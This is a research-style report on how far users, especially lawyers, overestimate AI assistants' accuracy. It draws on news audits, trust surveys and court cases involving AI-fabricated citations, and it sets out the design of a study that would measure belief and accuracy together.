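The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised the audit of news answers, which is reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 questions from their audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible.

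Journalists then rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added its own slant. For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues.

| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Significant issue with sourcing | 31% |
| Significant issue with accuracy | 20% |
| Significant issue with context | 14% |
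| At least one significant issue | 45% |
| At least one issue of any size | 81% |

When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, the answer was based on a satirical radio segment, as if it were a serious source. The accompanying link led to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information.

Gemini accounts for much of the overall result. It had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing, while the other three assistants averaged about 34%. In the BBC's own part of the audit, the share of answers with a significant issue fell to 37%, from 51% in an earlier round. The assistants have changed a great deal since, so these figures do not describe current products.

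According to the survey results in the audit's foreword, complete trust in AI summaries rose to almost half among adults under 35, and 42% of all adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

### Why the two percentages cannot be subtracted

The 45% is a share of answers, while the one-third who chose "completely" is a share of people. To calculate overestimation, we need to know what percentage of answers people expect to be right, and the survey figure doesn't show this for the other two-thirds.

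Suppose 35% of people completely trust AI and expect every answer to be free of significant faults, when in fact 55% are. If everyone else expects 31% of answers to be free of them, then:

average belief = 0.35 × 100 + 0.65 × 31 ≈ 55%

The survey is consistent with these people not overestimating the assistants on average. It is also consistent with an average overestimate of 38.5 points, because if everyone else expects 90%, the average belief is 93.5%.

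The size of the overestimate among people who answered "completely" depends on what they meant by "accurate". If they meant free of significant factual errors, the audit's figure is 80% and they overestimate by 20 points. If they meant free of any significant issue, they overestimate by 45 points, and if they meant free of any issue at all, by 81. Some may have meant only that they usually don't worry about accuracy.

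The two studies also concern different tasks. The survey covered summaries of information in general, while the audit used news questions, some of them hard. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Someone who mostly asks questions like the World Cup one has good reason to trust the assistants more.

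Many adults in a general survey may never ask an assistant about the news. According to the audit report, around 7% of people use AI assistants as a news source. In a Reuters Institute survey covering 45 markets, people who trust chatbots were several times more likely to use them for news, so an average over all adults probably understates trust among the people who could be misled.

Surveys of trust also give different impressions depending on the question. *Generative AI and news report 2025* (Reuters Institute, 2025) found that 50% of people who had seen AI answers in search results said they trusted them. A Pew Research Center survey in the US found that 46% of people who had seen such summaries did not trust them. The two results are compatible, but reported separately they could give opposite impressions of public trust.

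### What people report about checking

Asking people whether they check AI answers is less vague than asking whether they "trust" them. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. The researchers work at Google, which makes Gemini, and at the Ad Council Research Institute.

Most respondents knew that AI makes mistakes. Seventy per cent said it did so at least sometimes, 18% said rarely, and only 2% said never. Eleven per cent considered its results very trustworthy. But "sometimes" is as vague as the "occasionally" in Westlaw's notice. Several respondents wanted to know how often AI is wrong, and one asked what percentage of errors people find.

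Respondents answered an open question about whether they checked results, and if so why and how. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% reported checking at least sometimes and 13% said they always did. About a quarter of the 890 described comparing results with other sources, such as a web search.

People also gave reasons for not checking. Some used AI only for entertainment or other unimportant things. Others trusted it because it draws on the whole internet, or had checked at first and stopped after finding it reliable. Some used AI to save time and thought checking would defeat the purpose, and one admitted to laziness. Only some of these people overestimate AI, since the person who skips a check out of laziness may have an accurate idea of the risk.

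Another 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they already knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that this fails when the only errors are ones the user cannot spot. Checking this way can also lead users to overestimate the tool's reliability. Suppose a tool gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a user checks the 15 that look odd and finds eight errors. As far as the user knows, the tool was right 92% of the time, which is 12 percentage points too high.

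People may also report more checking than they do. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, a third of those who had seen AI answers said they always or often clicked the links, though the institute cautions that actual behaviour may differ. In the citation experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants hovered over a citation in only about 10% of answers. The two figures measure different things, but the gap between them is a reason not to treat reported checking as a record of behaviour.

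Accounts that people write unprompted have the opposite weakness, because writers may leave out checking that they did. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 Reddit stories about using AI for a legal problem and concluded that people acted on the advice because it sounded like a lawyer and reassured them. A minority of the writers described checking the advice, for instance by asking several models or other Reddit users, but most did not mention it. Some people probably did act for the reasons the paper gives, but others may have looked up the law without saying so.

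### Surveys of lawyers

Lawyers tend to express more worry than trust. LexisNexis' *Scaling up* reports a mid-2026 survey of 543 British legal professionals, in which AI adoption had reached 94%. The share concerned about inaccurate or made-up output had risen from 57% in early 2024 to 83%, and 52% worried about becoming too reliant on AI.

LexisNexis sells legal AI and has an interest in how readers interpret these results. It stresses that 81% of lawyers feel more comfortable with AI grounded in legal sources, which is what it offers. Worry about made-up cases can help sell such a product, so the rise in concern does not clearly go against the company's interest. The lawyers' preference is reasonable, because Lexis+ AI made fewer errors than GPT-4 in the 2024 test. But they would be overestimating the product's reliability if they assumed that legal sources prevent all errors.

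Concern, like trust, is hard to convert into a probability. A lawyer may be concerned because they expect one answer in five to be wrong, or because they expect only one in a thousand to be wrong but think that one could end their career. Concern may therefore rise because of news reports about lawyers being punished, even if lawyers' estimates of how often the tools fail have not changed.

Other surveys of the profession had similar results. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites interviews in which 85% of public defenders doubted that AI could reliably verify research. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students, and those who had come across made-up citations reported checking more often. The paper also tested AI models on Indian law and found a "high-confidence error rate" that was highest, at 31.7%, on questions about recent changes to statutes.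 The survey results concern the students' checking habits, not how likely they thought the tested models' answers were to be right.

### A database of court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database that is the main source on what happens when lawyers do not check AI output. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that someone had relied on content made up by AI. An opponent's accusation is normally not enough for inclusion, although Charlotin uses his judgement to include some unconfirmed cases. Each entry records who used the AI, which tool, if known, what was wrong, and any penalty.

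Most entries in the database involve false citations or quotations, but it also covers other uses of AI. In one Dutch tax case, a taxpayer's representative used ChatGPT to list ten cars "economically comparable" to a Ferrari 812 Superfast, and the court rejected the list as evidence.

*How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that the total was over 2,000 by mid-November 2026. Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, and more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Counts depend on which cases are included. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 British cases in October by counting suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

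They also depend on which courts' records are easy to find. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found about 720 federal and 340 state decisions among the American entries. Yet Hicks points out that the vast majority of American cases are in state courts. Federal filings are all in one online system, unlike state filings, so the database probably misses many state cases. Federal judges may also be more likely to discuss the problem in writing.

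Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases involving lawyers or paralegals, up to October 2025. Ninety per cent of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Of the 34 cases that named a tool, 18 involved ChatGPT, six a Westlaw tool and three a Lexis tool.

The analysis has no figures for how many lawyers in small firms use AI, or how many briefs lawyers write with each tool, so it can't show that lawyers in small firms trust AI more or that ChatGPT misleads lawyers more often than Westlaw's tools do. A lawyer working alone also has nobody else to check a brief, so the same belief about a tool's reliability is more likely to lead to a published mistake.

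### United States v. Farris

The Sixth Circuit's April 2026 decision in *United States v. Farris* contains an unusually full account of how AI errors reached a brief. The federal appeals judges put aside a drug defendant's appeal against his sentence to deal with the conduct of his court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe.

The defendant, John Farris, was challenging a sentence increase for playing a leading role in drug trafficking. The judges became suspicious because the file of Howe's main brief was named "CoCounsel Skill Results", after Thomson Reuters' AI assistant. They then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources, although all three sources were real.

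The brief also misdescribed two earlier decisions. It claimed that the court had reversed a similar increase in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld it. It also claimed that there was no evidence in *United States v. Anthony* that the defendant had supervised anyone, but he had conceded that he was a supervisor, and the court had ruled in his favour on a different point. These are errors of the kind that Magesh and colleagues found most often in legal tools, and a search for the case names would not have revealed them.

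Howe told the court that a staff member had uploaded documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft, and that he had then worked on the draft for six hours. He had not used the program for an appeal before and was not familiar with it. In 40 years of practice, no one had disciplined him. He accepted that he had failed to verify the draft. The court removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred the matter for possible disciplinary proceedings.

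Howe clearly overrelied on CoCounsel, since he used wrong output, but whether he overestimated it is less certain. The judges asked who wrote the briefs, whether AI had helped, and how Howe had checked the citations. They did not ask how accurate he had thought the draft was, because his duty to check did not depend on it. He may have assumed that a product from Westlaw's owner would quote cases correctly. Or he may have known that it could make mistakes, but spent his six hours on the argument or left the checking to his staff.

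### State Farm's lawyers and the missing citation check

A Los Angeles lawsuit provides better evidence of a false belief. A homeowner was suing the insurer State Farm after a fire and failed repairs. In August 2026, her lawyers told the court that State Farm's filings cited cases that did not exist. CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* reports that Jacquelene Robinson, an outside lawyer for State Farm, confirmed seven such citations across eight filings, along with incorrect case names and false quotations.

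Robinson had used a legal AI tool called Irys. She wrote to the court that she had mistakenly thought that it was tied to her firm's Westlaw subscription and that it "performed an internal cite check". Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* reports that Irys's current documentation describes one function for searching CourtListener, a free database of court decisions, and another for checking citations. Irys also advertises itself as an alternative to Westlaw. The current documentation and advertising don't establish which features Robinson had or used at the time.

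Robinson misunderstood what the tool did, which is different from misjudging how often it was right. A lawyer might correctly believe that 80% of an AI tool's citations are right, and also believe that a built-in check catches 95% of the rest. That lawyer expects 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 99% of the citations to be either right or caught. If the check never runs, the figure is 80%, and the lawyer has overestimated the tool by 19 percentage points despite knowing how accurate its unchecked citations are. A clear statement on the screen that nothing has checked the citations might correct this belief, but publishing the underlying model's error rate would not.

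*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports similar beliefs among lawyers in the first wave of cases, who often said they had not known that AI could invent information, or had thought the tool was equivalent to a database such as Westlaw. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, told a court that he had thought Google Bard was a "super-charged search engine".

People facing punishment have a reason to describe a mistake as an honest misunderstanding, so these explanations call for some caution. In an entry from Spain, a lawyer who had cited 19 invented decisions blamed a database error without offering evidence. Robinson's account is more specific than most and is consistent with her behaviour, but the only direct evidence of what she believed is what she wrote afterwards.

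The lead lawyer in the State Farm case, Kenneth Katel, told the court that he had not known his colleague was using AI. He was responsible for filings that contained the tool's errors, but he was relying on his colleague's work and therefore cannot have overestimated the tool.

### Why court records give no rate

A court decision about AI errors is the last in a chain of events. Someone uses AI for a filing, an error survives, somebody notices it, a judge discusses it in writing, and Charlotin finds the decision. The number of recorded cases is roughly:

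AI-assisted filings × share with a surviving error × share of those that reach the database

Nobody knows the first number. Suppose 8% of filings with a surviving error reach the database. The 800 cases involving lawyers could then come from a million AI-assisted filings, 1% of which contained an error:

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.08 = 800

They could equally come from 50,000 filings, 20% of which contained one:

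50,000 × 0.20 × 0.08 = 800

The 8% is also invented, and the real figure has probably changed as judges and opposing lawyers have learned what to look for. A rising count could therefore mean more AI use, more carelessness or better detection. In a Law360 Pulse survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The number of cases would probably have grown somewhat even if lawyers had become more careful.

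The share that anyone notices also depends on the type of error. The table adapts a list by Hicks.

| Error | What it takes to notice it |
|---|---|
| The cited case does not exist | A quick search |
| The case exists but does not support the point | A careful reading of the case |
| Another court has since overturned the case | A service that tracks later decisions |
| The brief gives up a good argument | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

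An opposing lawyer can find an invented case in seconds and has every reason to report it. The last kind of error helps the opposing lawyer, who will probably not report it. The database must therefore contain a much larger share of the invented cases than of the subtler errors. Mistakes in contracts or in advice to clients may never come before a judge.

Because the database contains only cases that went wrong, it also leaves out lawyers who trusted a tool blindly and were lucky, and lawyers who trusted it just as much but checked anyway and corrected its errors. A study of belief would need both groups.

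Even a complete count would not show whether lawyers failed to check AI output because they trusted it or because they were rushed. Pfefferkorn writes that in many of the 114 cases the lawyer had not understood that AI could produce inaccurate results, but also describes heavy caseloads, health problems and poor support from staff. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) argues that citing unread cases predates AI, since litigators have long reused citations from old documents and relied on summaries, although a lawyer with over 30 years' practice replied in the comments that they had never seen this.

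People without a lawyer may rely on an AI assistant because they have no way to check its output, rather than because they trust it. In a Wisconsin appeal, a woman representing herself cited at least four cases that did not exist. After her opponent pointed this out, she filed a reply citing eight new cases, and the court could not find four of those either. By then she had good reason to know her source was unreliable, but she may still have believed it, or she may have had nothing else to use.

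### The cost of checking

Verifying everything, the obvious precaution after such cases, takes time. Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that the more efficient AI makes lawyers, the more they need to check its output, so its net value to them is often negligible. The checking is necessary because lawyers owe strict duties of honesty to the court, while AI models have no reliable connection to the facts and do not show how they reached an answer. According to a passage quoted in LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, people greatly overestimate the value of AI to legal practice because they underestimate the burden of verification. This mistake is separate from overestimating accuracy, since a lawyer could know a tool's error rate exactly and still overestimate the time it will save.

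The lawyers in the Vals test took about 23 minutes per question. Suppose an AI tool answers the same question in one minute and cites six cases, and a lawyer needs four minutes to check each:

time saved = 23 − (1 + 6 × 4) = −2 minutes

If checking took two minutes per case, the lawyer would save ten minutes. The saving depends on how long checking takes, which Yuvaraj (2025) does not claim to have measured. The argument in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* is a hypothesis, supported by the error rates from the 2024 test and by the court cases.

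Slaw's article objects that only the additional checking should count against AI, because a lawyer who researches a question by hand also reads the important cases, and the 23 minutes include that reading. It also argues that editing a reasonable draft is faster than starting from nothing. The lawyer who replied in the comments thought that AI does add a new burden, because textbooks and legal databases do not send people looking for cases that never existed, and because a lawyer must also look for what the AI left out. Neither side has timed lawyers doing the work with and without AI.

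A more practical reply is to match the checking to the stakes. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) notes that verification costs little for low-stakes tasks and a lot for core legal work, and Yuvaraj accepts that the technology is useful in some contexts. A check is worth making when:

p × d × H > c

Here p is the probability that the answer is wrong, d is the probability that a check catches the error, H is the harm the error would do, and c is the cost of checking. In this invented example, a check costs $50 of a lawyer's time and catches 90% of errors. The tool is wrong 20% of the time, but the lawyer believes it is wrong only 2% of the time.

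| Use of the answer | Harm if wrong | Real value of a check | Value as the lawyer sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background note | $200 | $36 | $3.60 |
| Advice on a small claim | $2,000 | $360 | $36 |
| Citation in a court filing | $10,000 | $1,800 | $180 |

The lawyer is right to skip checking the background note and to check the citation. Overestimating the tool changes only the decision about the small claim, which the lawyer should check but does not. The $10,000 figure is plausible, since CalMatters reports a fine of that size for a California lawyer whose brief contained 21 made-up quotations. In practice, lawyers cannot rely on this calculation for court filings, because the Sixth Circuit expects them to examine every citation, however unlikely an error is.

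Applied to the court cases, the same calculation implies that a lawyer who weighs costs and benefits would skip checking a filing only if they thought the chance of an error was below about 0.6%, or one in 180. Robinson may have believed the chance was roughly that low, since she thought the citations had already been checked. But a lawyer who knew that AI sometimes invents cases and still filed the brief unchecked was probably not acting on an estimate of the tool's accuracy.

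## Designing a study that measures belief and accuracy together

Steyvers and colleagues measured belief and accuracy on the same quiz answers. A study of lawyers using an AI research assistant could do the same. Each lawyer would estimate how likely an answer is to be free of material error, and experts would mark the same answer. About 60 lawyers rating ten answers each would be enough to measure overestimation to within roughly five percentage points.

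It is easy to subtract an assistant's measured accuracy from the accuracy users believe it has, but ordinary design choices can produce a false gap or hide a real one. The choice of questions probably matters most.

### The model study

Suppose 62 lawyers at several firms already use the same research assistant. For a month, they ask it questions that come up in their work. Software picks ten of each lawyer's questions at random before the answers appear, so nobody can choose ones that are unusually hard or that make the tool look good.

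When the answer to a selected query appears, the lawyer reads it and estimates the probability, from 0 to 100%, that it contains no material error. The instructions define a material error as a false statement, an unsupported citation or an omission that would change a competent lawyer's advice. The lawyer then continues working as usual, which may include opening a cited case or searching another database, and estimates the probability again when finished.

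| Record | When | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of correct answers out of 100 | Before the first query and after the last | Belief about the tool |
| Probability that this answer is free of material error | On reading it, and again when finished | Belief about one answer, before and after checking |
| Sources opened, other searches and time spent | Throughout | Checking |
| Experts' marks | Afterwards | Accuracy |

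The software has to record participants' checking because their own accounts of it can be misleading. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), an experiment with hard medical questions, one participant reported carefully verifying information through web searches and feeling very confident, but got half the answers wrong.

The firms then remove client details, and two experts in the relevant field mark each answer without seeing the lawyer's ratings or searches. They mark the saved text, since a language model may answer the same question differently the next day. They also look for missing authorities, sampling if necessary, as in the STAIRS study. The researchers register their definition of a material error and their analysis plan in advance, as the Stanford and Yale team did with its queries.

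The first ratings measure overestimation, and the second show whether checking helped the lawyers tell good answers from bad ones. If the lawyers wrote their own answers first, the study could use the usual measures of appropriate reliance, but few lawyers work that way.

### One answer or a hundred

The lawyers also estimate how many of 100 answers to queries like theirs would be free of material error. A consistent person's estimate should roughly match the average of their ratings for single answers, but people are often inconsistent.

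Fleisig and Zakay (2014), in *The confidence-frequency effect*, had 40 students answer 40 two-option general-knowledge questions, rate their confidence in each answer, and then estimate how many they had got right. The students got 70.9% right. Their confidence averaged 76.9%, six points too high, but they estimated that they had got only 57.3% right, 14 points too low.

Fleisig and Zakay suggest that, to estimate how many answers they got right, people count the ones they were sure of, add about half of their guesses, and ignore the rest. Suppose someone answers ten questions and is 100% confident in three answers, 70% in another three and 50% in the remaining four. Their average confidence is 71%, which corresponds to about seven right answers. The shortcut gives 3 + 2 = 5, because it leaves out the three answers rated at 70%.

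People may also draw on different evidence for the two estimates. A lawyer can use an answer's wording and citations to rate it, but may think of the company's advertising, or of colleagues punished for citing invented cases, when estimating how many answers are correct. With a legal tool, the estimated total could therefore be higher or lower than the ratings of single answers imply. The difference is not always large. In the experiment with law school admission questions, people's confidence in single answers averaged about 80%, and they estimated that they had got 82% right.

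The ratings of single answers are the better basis for calculating overestimation, because the experts will mark those same answers. The estimate out of 100 is closer to what a lawyer would use when deciding whether to buy the tool. If the two measures disagree, the researchers should report both, since choosing one after seeing the results could change the finding from overestimation to underestimation.

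### Rewarding honest estimates

A lawyer with no incentive to rate accurately may enter 90% every time to get back to work. The researchers could pay a bonus for accurate ratings, but a poorly chosen bonus formula would reward exaggerated ones.

Suppose the penalty is the distance between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. A lawyer who believes an answer is 70% likely to be good and says so expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Claiming certainty lowers the expected penalty to 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, so this rule gives the lawyer an incentive to overstate their confidence.

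Squaring the distance fixes the problem. If c is the stated confidence and p is the probability the lawyer really believes, then:

expected penalty = p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The lawyer's choice of c affects only the term (c − p)², which is zero when c equals p and positive otherwise. The table shows the penalties for a lawyer who believes an answer is 70% likely to be good.

| Stated confidence | Penalty if the answer is good | Penalty if it is bad | Expected penalty |
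|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 85% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

This is the Brier score applied to a single answer. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier introduced it in 1950 to stop forecasters from gaming their scores. Statisticians call a rule strictly proper if only an honest report gives the best expected score.

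But the rule rewards honesty only weakly. Saying 80% when you believe 70% adds only 0.01 to the expected penalty. A lawyer who dislikes risk may also give an answer closer to 50%, where the penalty is the same whatever the experts decide. Economists deal with risk aversion by using the score to set the chance of winning a fixed prize, so anyone who wants the best chance of winning should be honest.

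Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested this version on University of Pittsburgh students in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. The computer picked a red or a blue urn, and the students knew the probability of each, so the researchers knew what an honest report would be. When the probability of red was 80%, reporting 80% gave a student an 84% chance of winning $8, and reporting 70% gave an 83% chance.

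Students who saw these odds often shifted their reports towards 50%, while those who did not see them were more truthful and showed no consistent bias. *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), an earlier version of the work, found that over 40% of reports were false when the incentives were explained, and that only 15% of participants were truthful throughout.

Shading of this kind would hide overestimation. If the tool is right 70% of the time and lawyers who believe it is right 90% of the time report 80%, the measured gap is 10 points instead of 20. The researchers should tell lawyers that honest ratings earn the most, and leave the formula out of the main instructions. They should also pay the bonus only at the end, because lawyers who see their scores during the study will learn how accurate the tool is.

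### How hard questions widen the gap

Suppose a lawyer estimates that every research tool is right 85% of the time. The lawyer overestimates a tool that is right 65% of the time by 20 points and underestimates one that is right 95% of the time by 10 points. The same errors occur with a single tool if it gets 65% of hard queries and 95% of easy ones right and the lawyer estimates 85% for both. Researchers who test only hard queries will report that lawyers seriously overestimate the tool, and those who test only easy ones will report that lawyers are too sceptical.

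Researchers studying people's confidence in their own knowledge ran into this problem decades ago. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) reviewed results from 130 groups of people who had answered two-option general-knowledge questions. For 35 of the groups, researchers had drawn the questions at random from a defined population, for example by picking pairs from a list of all the world's countries. For the other 95, they had chosen the questions in some other way or had not explained how.

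| Questions | Average confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by researchers | 73% | 64% | 9 points |
| Drawn at random | 73% | 72% | 1 point |

People were equally confident in both cases, but they got fewer of the chosen questions right. Juslin and colleagues favour the explanation that question writers like surprising facts. A rule of thumb that usually works, such as assuming that a more familiar city is larger, fails on a question someone picked because the answer is unexpected.

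When Juslin and colleagues compared sets on which people got about 65% right, overconfidence was ten points for the chosen questions and five for the random ones, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. A legal test full of fictional judges and recently overruled cases could similarly inflate overconfidence, because it contains many more traps than a lawyer normally meets. Such a test is good for finding a tool's weaknesses, but subtracting the tool's accuracy on it from lawyers' everyday confidence would exaggerate how far they overestimate the tool's reliability.

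Random sampling of real queries solves this problem, but it doesn't show whether the lawyers' confidence is specific to the tool. If they say 85% and the tool is right 70% of the time, they may think too highly of that tool in particular, or they may say 85% about any tool. The researchers can find out by including a second tool with a different error rate. If the lawyers also say 85% about a tool that is right 90% of the time, they can't tell the tools apart, and a general warning about AI would make them underestimate the better tool by even more.

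### When random error looks like overconfidence

Random error can also produce the hard–easy effect, in which people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Suppose lawyers judge answers perfectly but enter their ratings carelessly. Half the answers have a 60% chance of being right and half have an 80% chance. Each rating is ten points too high or too low, at random.

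| Stated confidence | Which answers get this rating | Share right | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Half of the 60% answers | 60% | 10 points too low |
| 70% | Half of each kind | 70% | None |
| 90% | Half of the 80% answers | 80% | 10 points too high |

The lawyers have no bias, but regression to the mean makes them appear overconfident when they say 90% and underconfident when they say 50%. The highest ratings are partly due to upward errors, so the answers that received them are less reliable than their ratings. If the researchers instead group the answers by their true chance of being right, the ratings average exactly 60% and 80%, and the apparent bias disappears.

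Erev et al. (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and found that the same data could show overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on whether they grouped the judgments by stated confidence or by actual probability. They then reproduced both results with a model in which people's true judgments vary only by random error.

Random slips in reported confidence have little effect on average overestimation, because they cancel out. In the example, average overestimation is zero, while carelessness alone produces an expected calibration error of five points. Near the ends of the scale, however, the slips no longer cancel out. A lawyer who is 98% sure of every answer can slip downwards a long way but upwards by only two points, so random error lowers the average reported confidence and hides some overestimation.

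A related problem is that lawyers receive different numbers of correct answers by chance. If every answer has a 70% chance of being correct and every lawyer estimates 70%, some lawyers will still happen to receive nine correct answers out of ten and others only five. The first group will seem to underestimate the tool by 20 points and the second to overestimate it by 20, although nobody has misjudged it. If the researchers sort lawyers by how many correct answers they received, they are almost certain to find a hard–easy effect.

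Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, proves that this is close to unavoidable. When researchers compare tests by the share of correct answers, the effect appears whenever:

SD(confidence) × correlation(confidence, accuracy) < SD(accuracy)

SD, the standard deviation, measures how much the averages vary from test to test. Confidence usually varies less than accuracy, and the correlation is never above 1, so nearly everyone meets the condition. Merkle points out that a perfectly calibrated person meets it, and so does a student who rushes through a 45-minute experiment in three minutes, giving ratings unrelated to the questions. Researchers who find the effect therefore learn almost nothing about how people form their judgments.

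Some of the effect may still be real. In data from their own laboratory, Juslin and colleagues found that overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every ten-point rise in the share of correct answers. After they corrected for errors at the ends of the scale and chance variation in the scores, it fell by only 2.0 points. The same journal published a critique of Erev's paper in 2000.

The life-expectancy test by Michael and colleagues takes the difficulty of each question from official tables rather than from the models' scores, so luck in the scores doesn't affect the measure of difficulty. Overconfidence still rose by 7.3 points for every ten points of difficulty in ordinary chat models, but by only 1.7 in models that reason at length. So when researchers measure difficulty independently, the rise in overconfidence can show how well someone adjusts their confidence to hard questions.

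In the legal study, experts could sort the queries into routine and difficult ones before anyone marks the answers. The researchers could then compare overestimation between the two groups, and chance variation in the marks would not affect which group a query was in.

### Agreeing on what counts as correct

Lawyers who take "correct" to mean only "reaches the right conclusion" will seem to overestimate the tool if the experts also count omissions as errors. Writing a definition may not prevent this, because lawyers and experts can read it differently. Before the study, the researchers could show both groups the same 20 descriptions of flawed answers and ask which flaws are material. If the experts call 15 of them material and the lawyers only 8, the definition needs more work. The descriptions should not come from the tool being studied, so that they don't influence the lawyers' estimates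 of how often it fails.

Mistakes by the experts also affect the result. Suppose 80% of the answers really are free of material error, and an expert misjudges 10% of answers of either kind:

measured accuracy = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

The expert's mistakes make the tool look six percentage points less accurate than it is, and increase the lawyers' apparent overestimation by the same amount. The mistakes do not cancel out because there are more good answers than bad ones to misjudge. If two experts mark every answer and a third settles disagreements, measured accuracy rises to about 78%, provided that all three make their mistakes independently.

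Sometimes the experts disagree because the law is unsettled. Forcing them to agree on a verdict would treat a lawyer's reasonable doubt as an error. The researchers could instead record the share of experts who accept the answer. If two out of three do, the outcome is 0.67, and a lawyer's estimate of 67% would be correct. The squared penalty still rewards lawyers for reporting their honest estimates.

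Researchers also have to measure beliefs and accuracy in the same period. If lawyers surveyed in 2026 estimate that a tool is right 85% of the time, and researchers compare that with a 2024 test result of 65%, the researchers will report that lawyers overestimate the tool by 20 points. But if the current version is right 90% of the time, the lawyers underestimate it by five points. The law changes too, so the experts should judge each answer by the law on the day the lawyer received it, even if a court later overruled a case that the answer relied on.

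### How many answers the study needs

If nearly all of the lawyers' ratings are close to the same number, the uncertainty in the result comes almost entirely from the marks. For a tool that is right 70% of the time, the number of independent answers needed for a margin of five points, at 95% confidence, is:

n = 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² ≈ 323

Ten answers from one lawyer are not fully independent. A tax lawyer may ask all ten questions about a subject the tool handles badly, and someone who trusts the tool will rate all ten answers highly. If the errors in one lawyer's ratings have a correlation of 0.1, the required number of answers rises by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 610, so the model study has 62 lawyers.

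| Margin of error | Independent answers | Ten answers per lawyer, correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 81 | about 150 |
| 5 points | 323 | about 610 |
| 3 points | 897 | about 1,700 |

Without a pilot, the correlation is a guess. If it is 0.3, a five-point margin would need about 1,200 answers. Recruiting more lawyers and asking each to rate fewer answers would reduce that total, because the factor rises with the number of answers per person. If the correlation is 0.1 and each lawyer rates five answers, 91 lawyers would be enough, for a total of 455 answers.

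Showing all 62 lawyers the same ten answers would be much cheaper, since the experts would have only ten to mark. This would still produce 620 ratings, but the estimate of the tool's accuracy would rest on ten answers and have a margin of error of about 28 points. The study would measure how far the lawyers overestimated those ten answers rather than the tool as a whole.

Marking is probably the main expense. If two experts each spend half an hour on each of 620 answers, marking takes 620 hours, not counting the time a third expert needs to settle disagreements. Comparing two tools with the same five-point margin on the difference would require about 1,230 answers from each.

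### Planting errors

Natural errors show how often the tool fails, but they are a poor test of what lawyers can detect because the researchers cannot control which kinds occur. In a separate session, the researchers could take answers that experts have confirmed as correct, alter some of them, and give the full set to lawyers. One altered answer might state the opposite of a court's decision, another might cite an overruled case, and a third might leave out a filing deadline. The researchers can then compare how often lawyers detect each kind of error.

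This session should use invented clients, because a false statement planted in real work could harm someone. It should come after the month of normal use, since lawyers who notice several planted errors may lower their opinion of the tool. The overestimation figure must exclude this session's ratings because the researchers decided how many of the answers would be wrong.

The researchers have to count false alarms, meaning correct answers that a lawyer flags as wrong, as well as the planted errors that the lawyer catches. If they counted only the caught errors, a lawyer who rejected every answer would get a perfect score without learning which answers to use.

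*EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and had experts review the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. They caught larger errors more often, finding 29% of the ratings that were wrong by two points and 55% of those that were wrong by four.

Suppose lawyers had the same rates with a tool that gives 70 good answers and 30 bad ones:

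bad answers flagged = 30 × 0.44 ≈ 13

good answers flagged = 70 × 0.10 = 7

About two-thirds of the 20 flagged answers would actually be bad. The 80 that the lawyers accepted would still include 17 bad ones, so flagging would have reduced the error rate from 30% to 21%. It would also have created extra work on seven good answers.

Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. Fox and colleagues found that the same AI judge scored 0.94 on errors they had constructed and 0.83 on errors written by physicians, where 0.5 is chance. Real documents can also contain several mistakes, while the researchers planted only one in each. A legal study could reduce the problem by reusing mistakes the tool actually made, which the experts will have collected while marking the main study.

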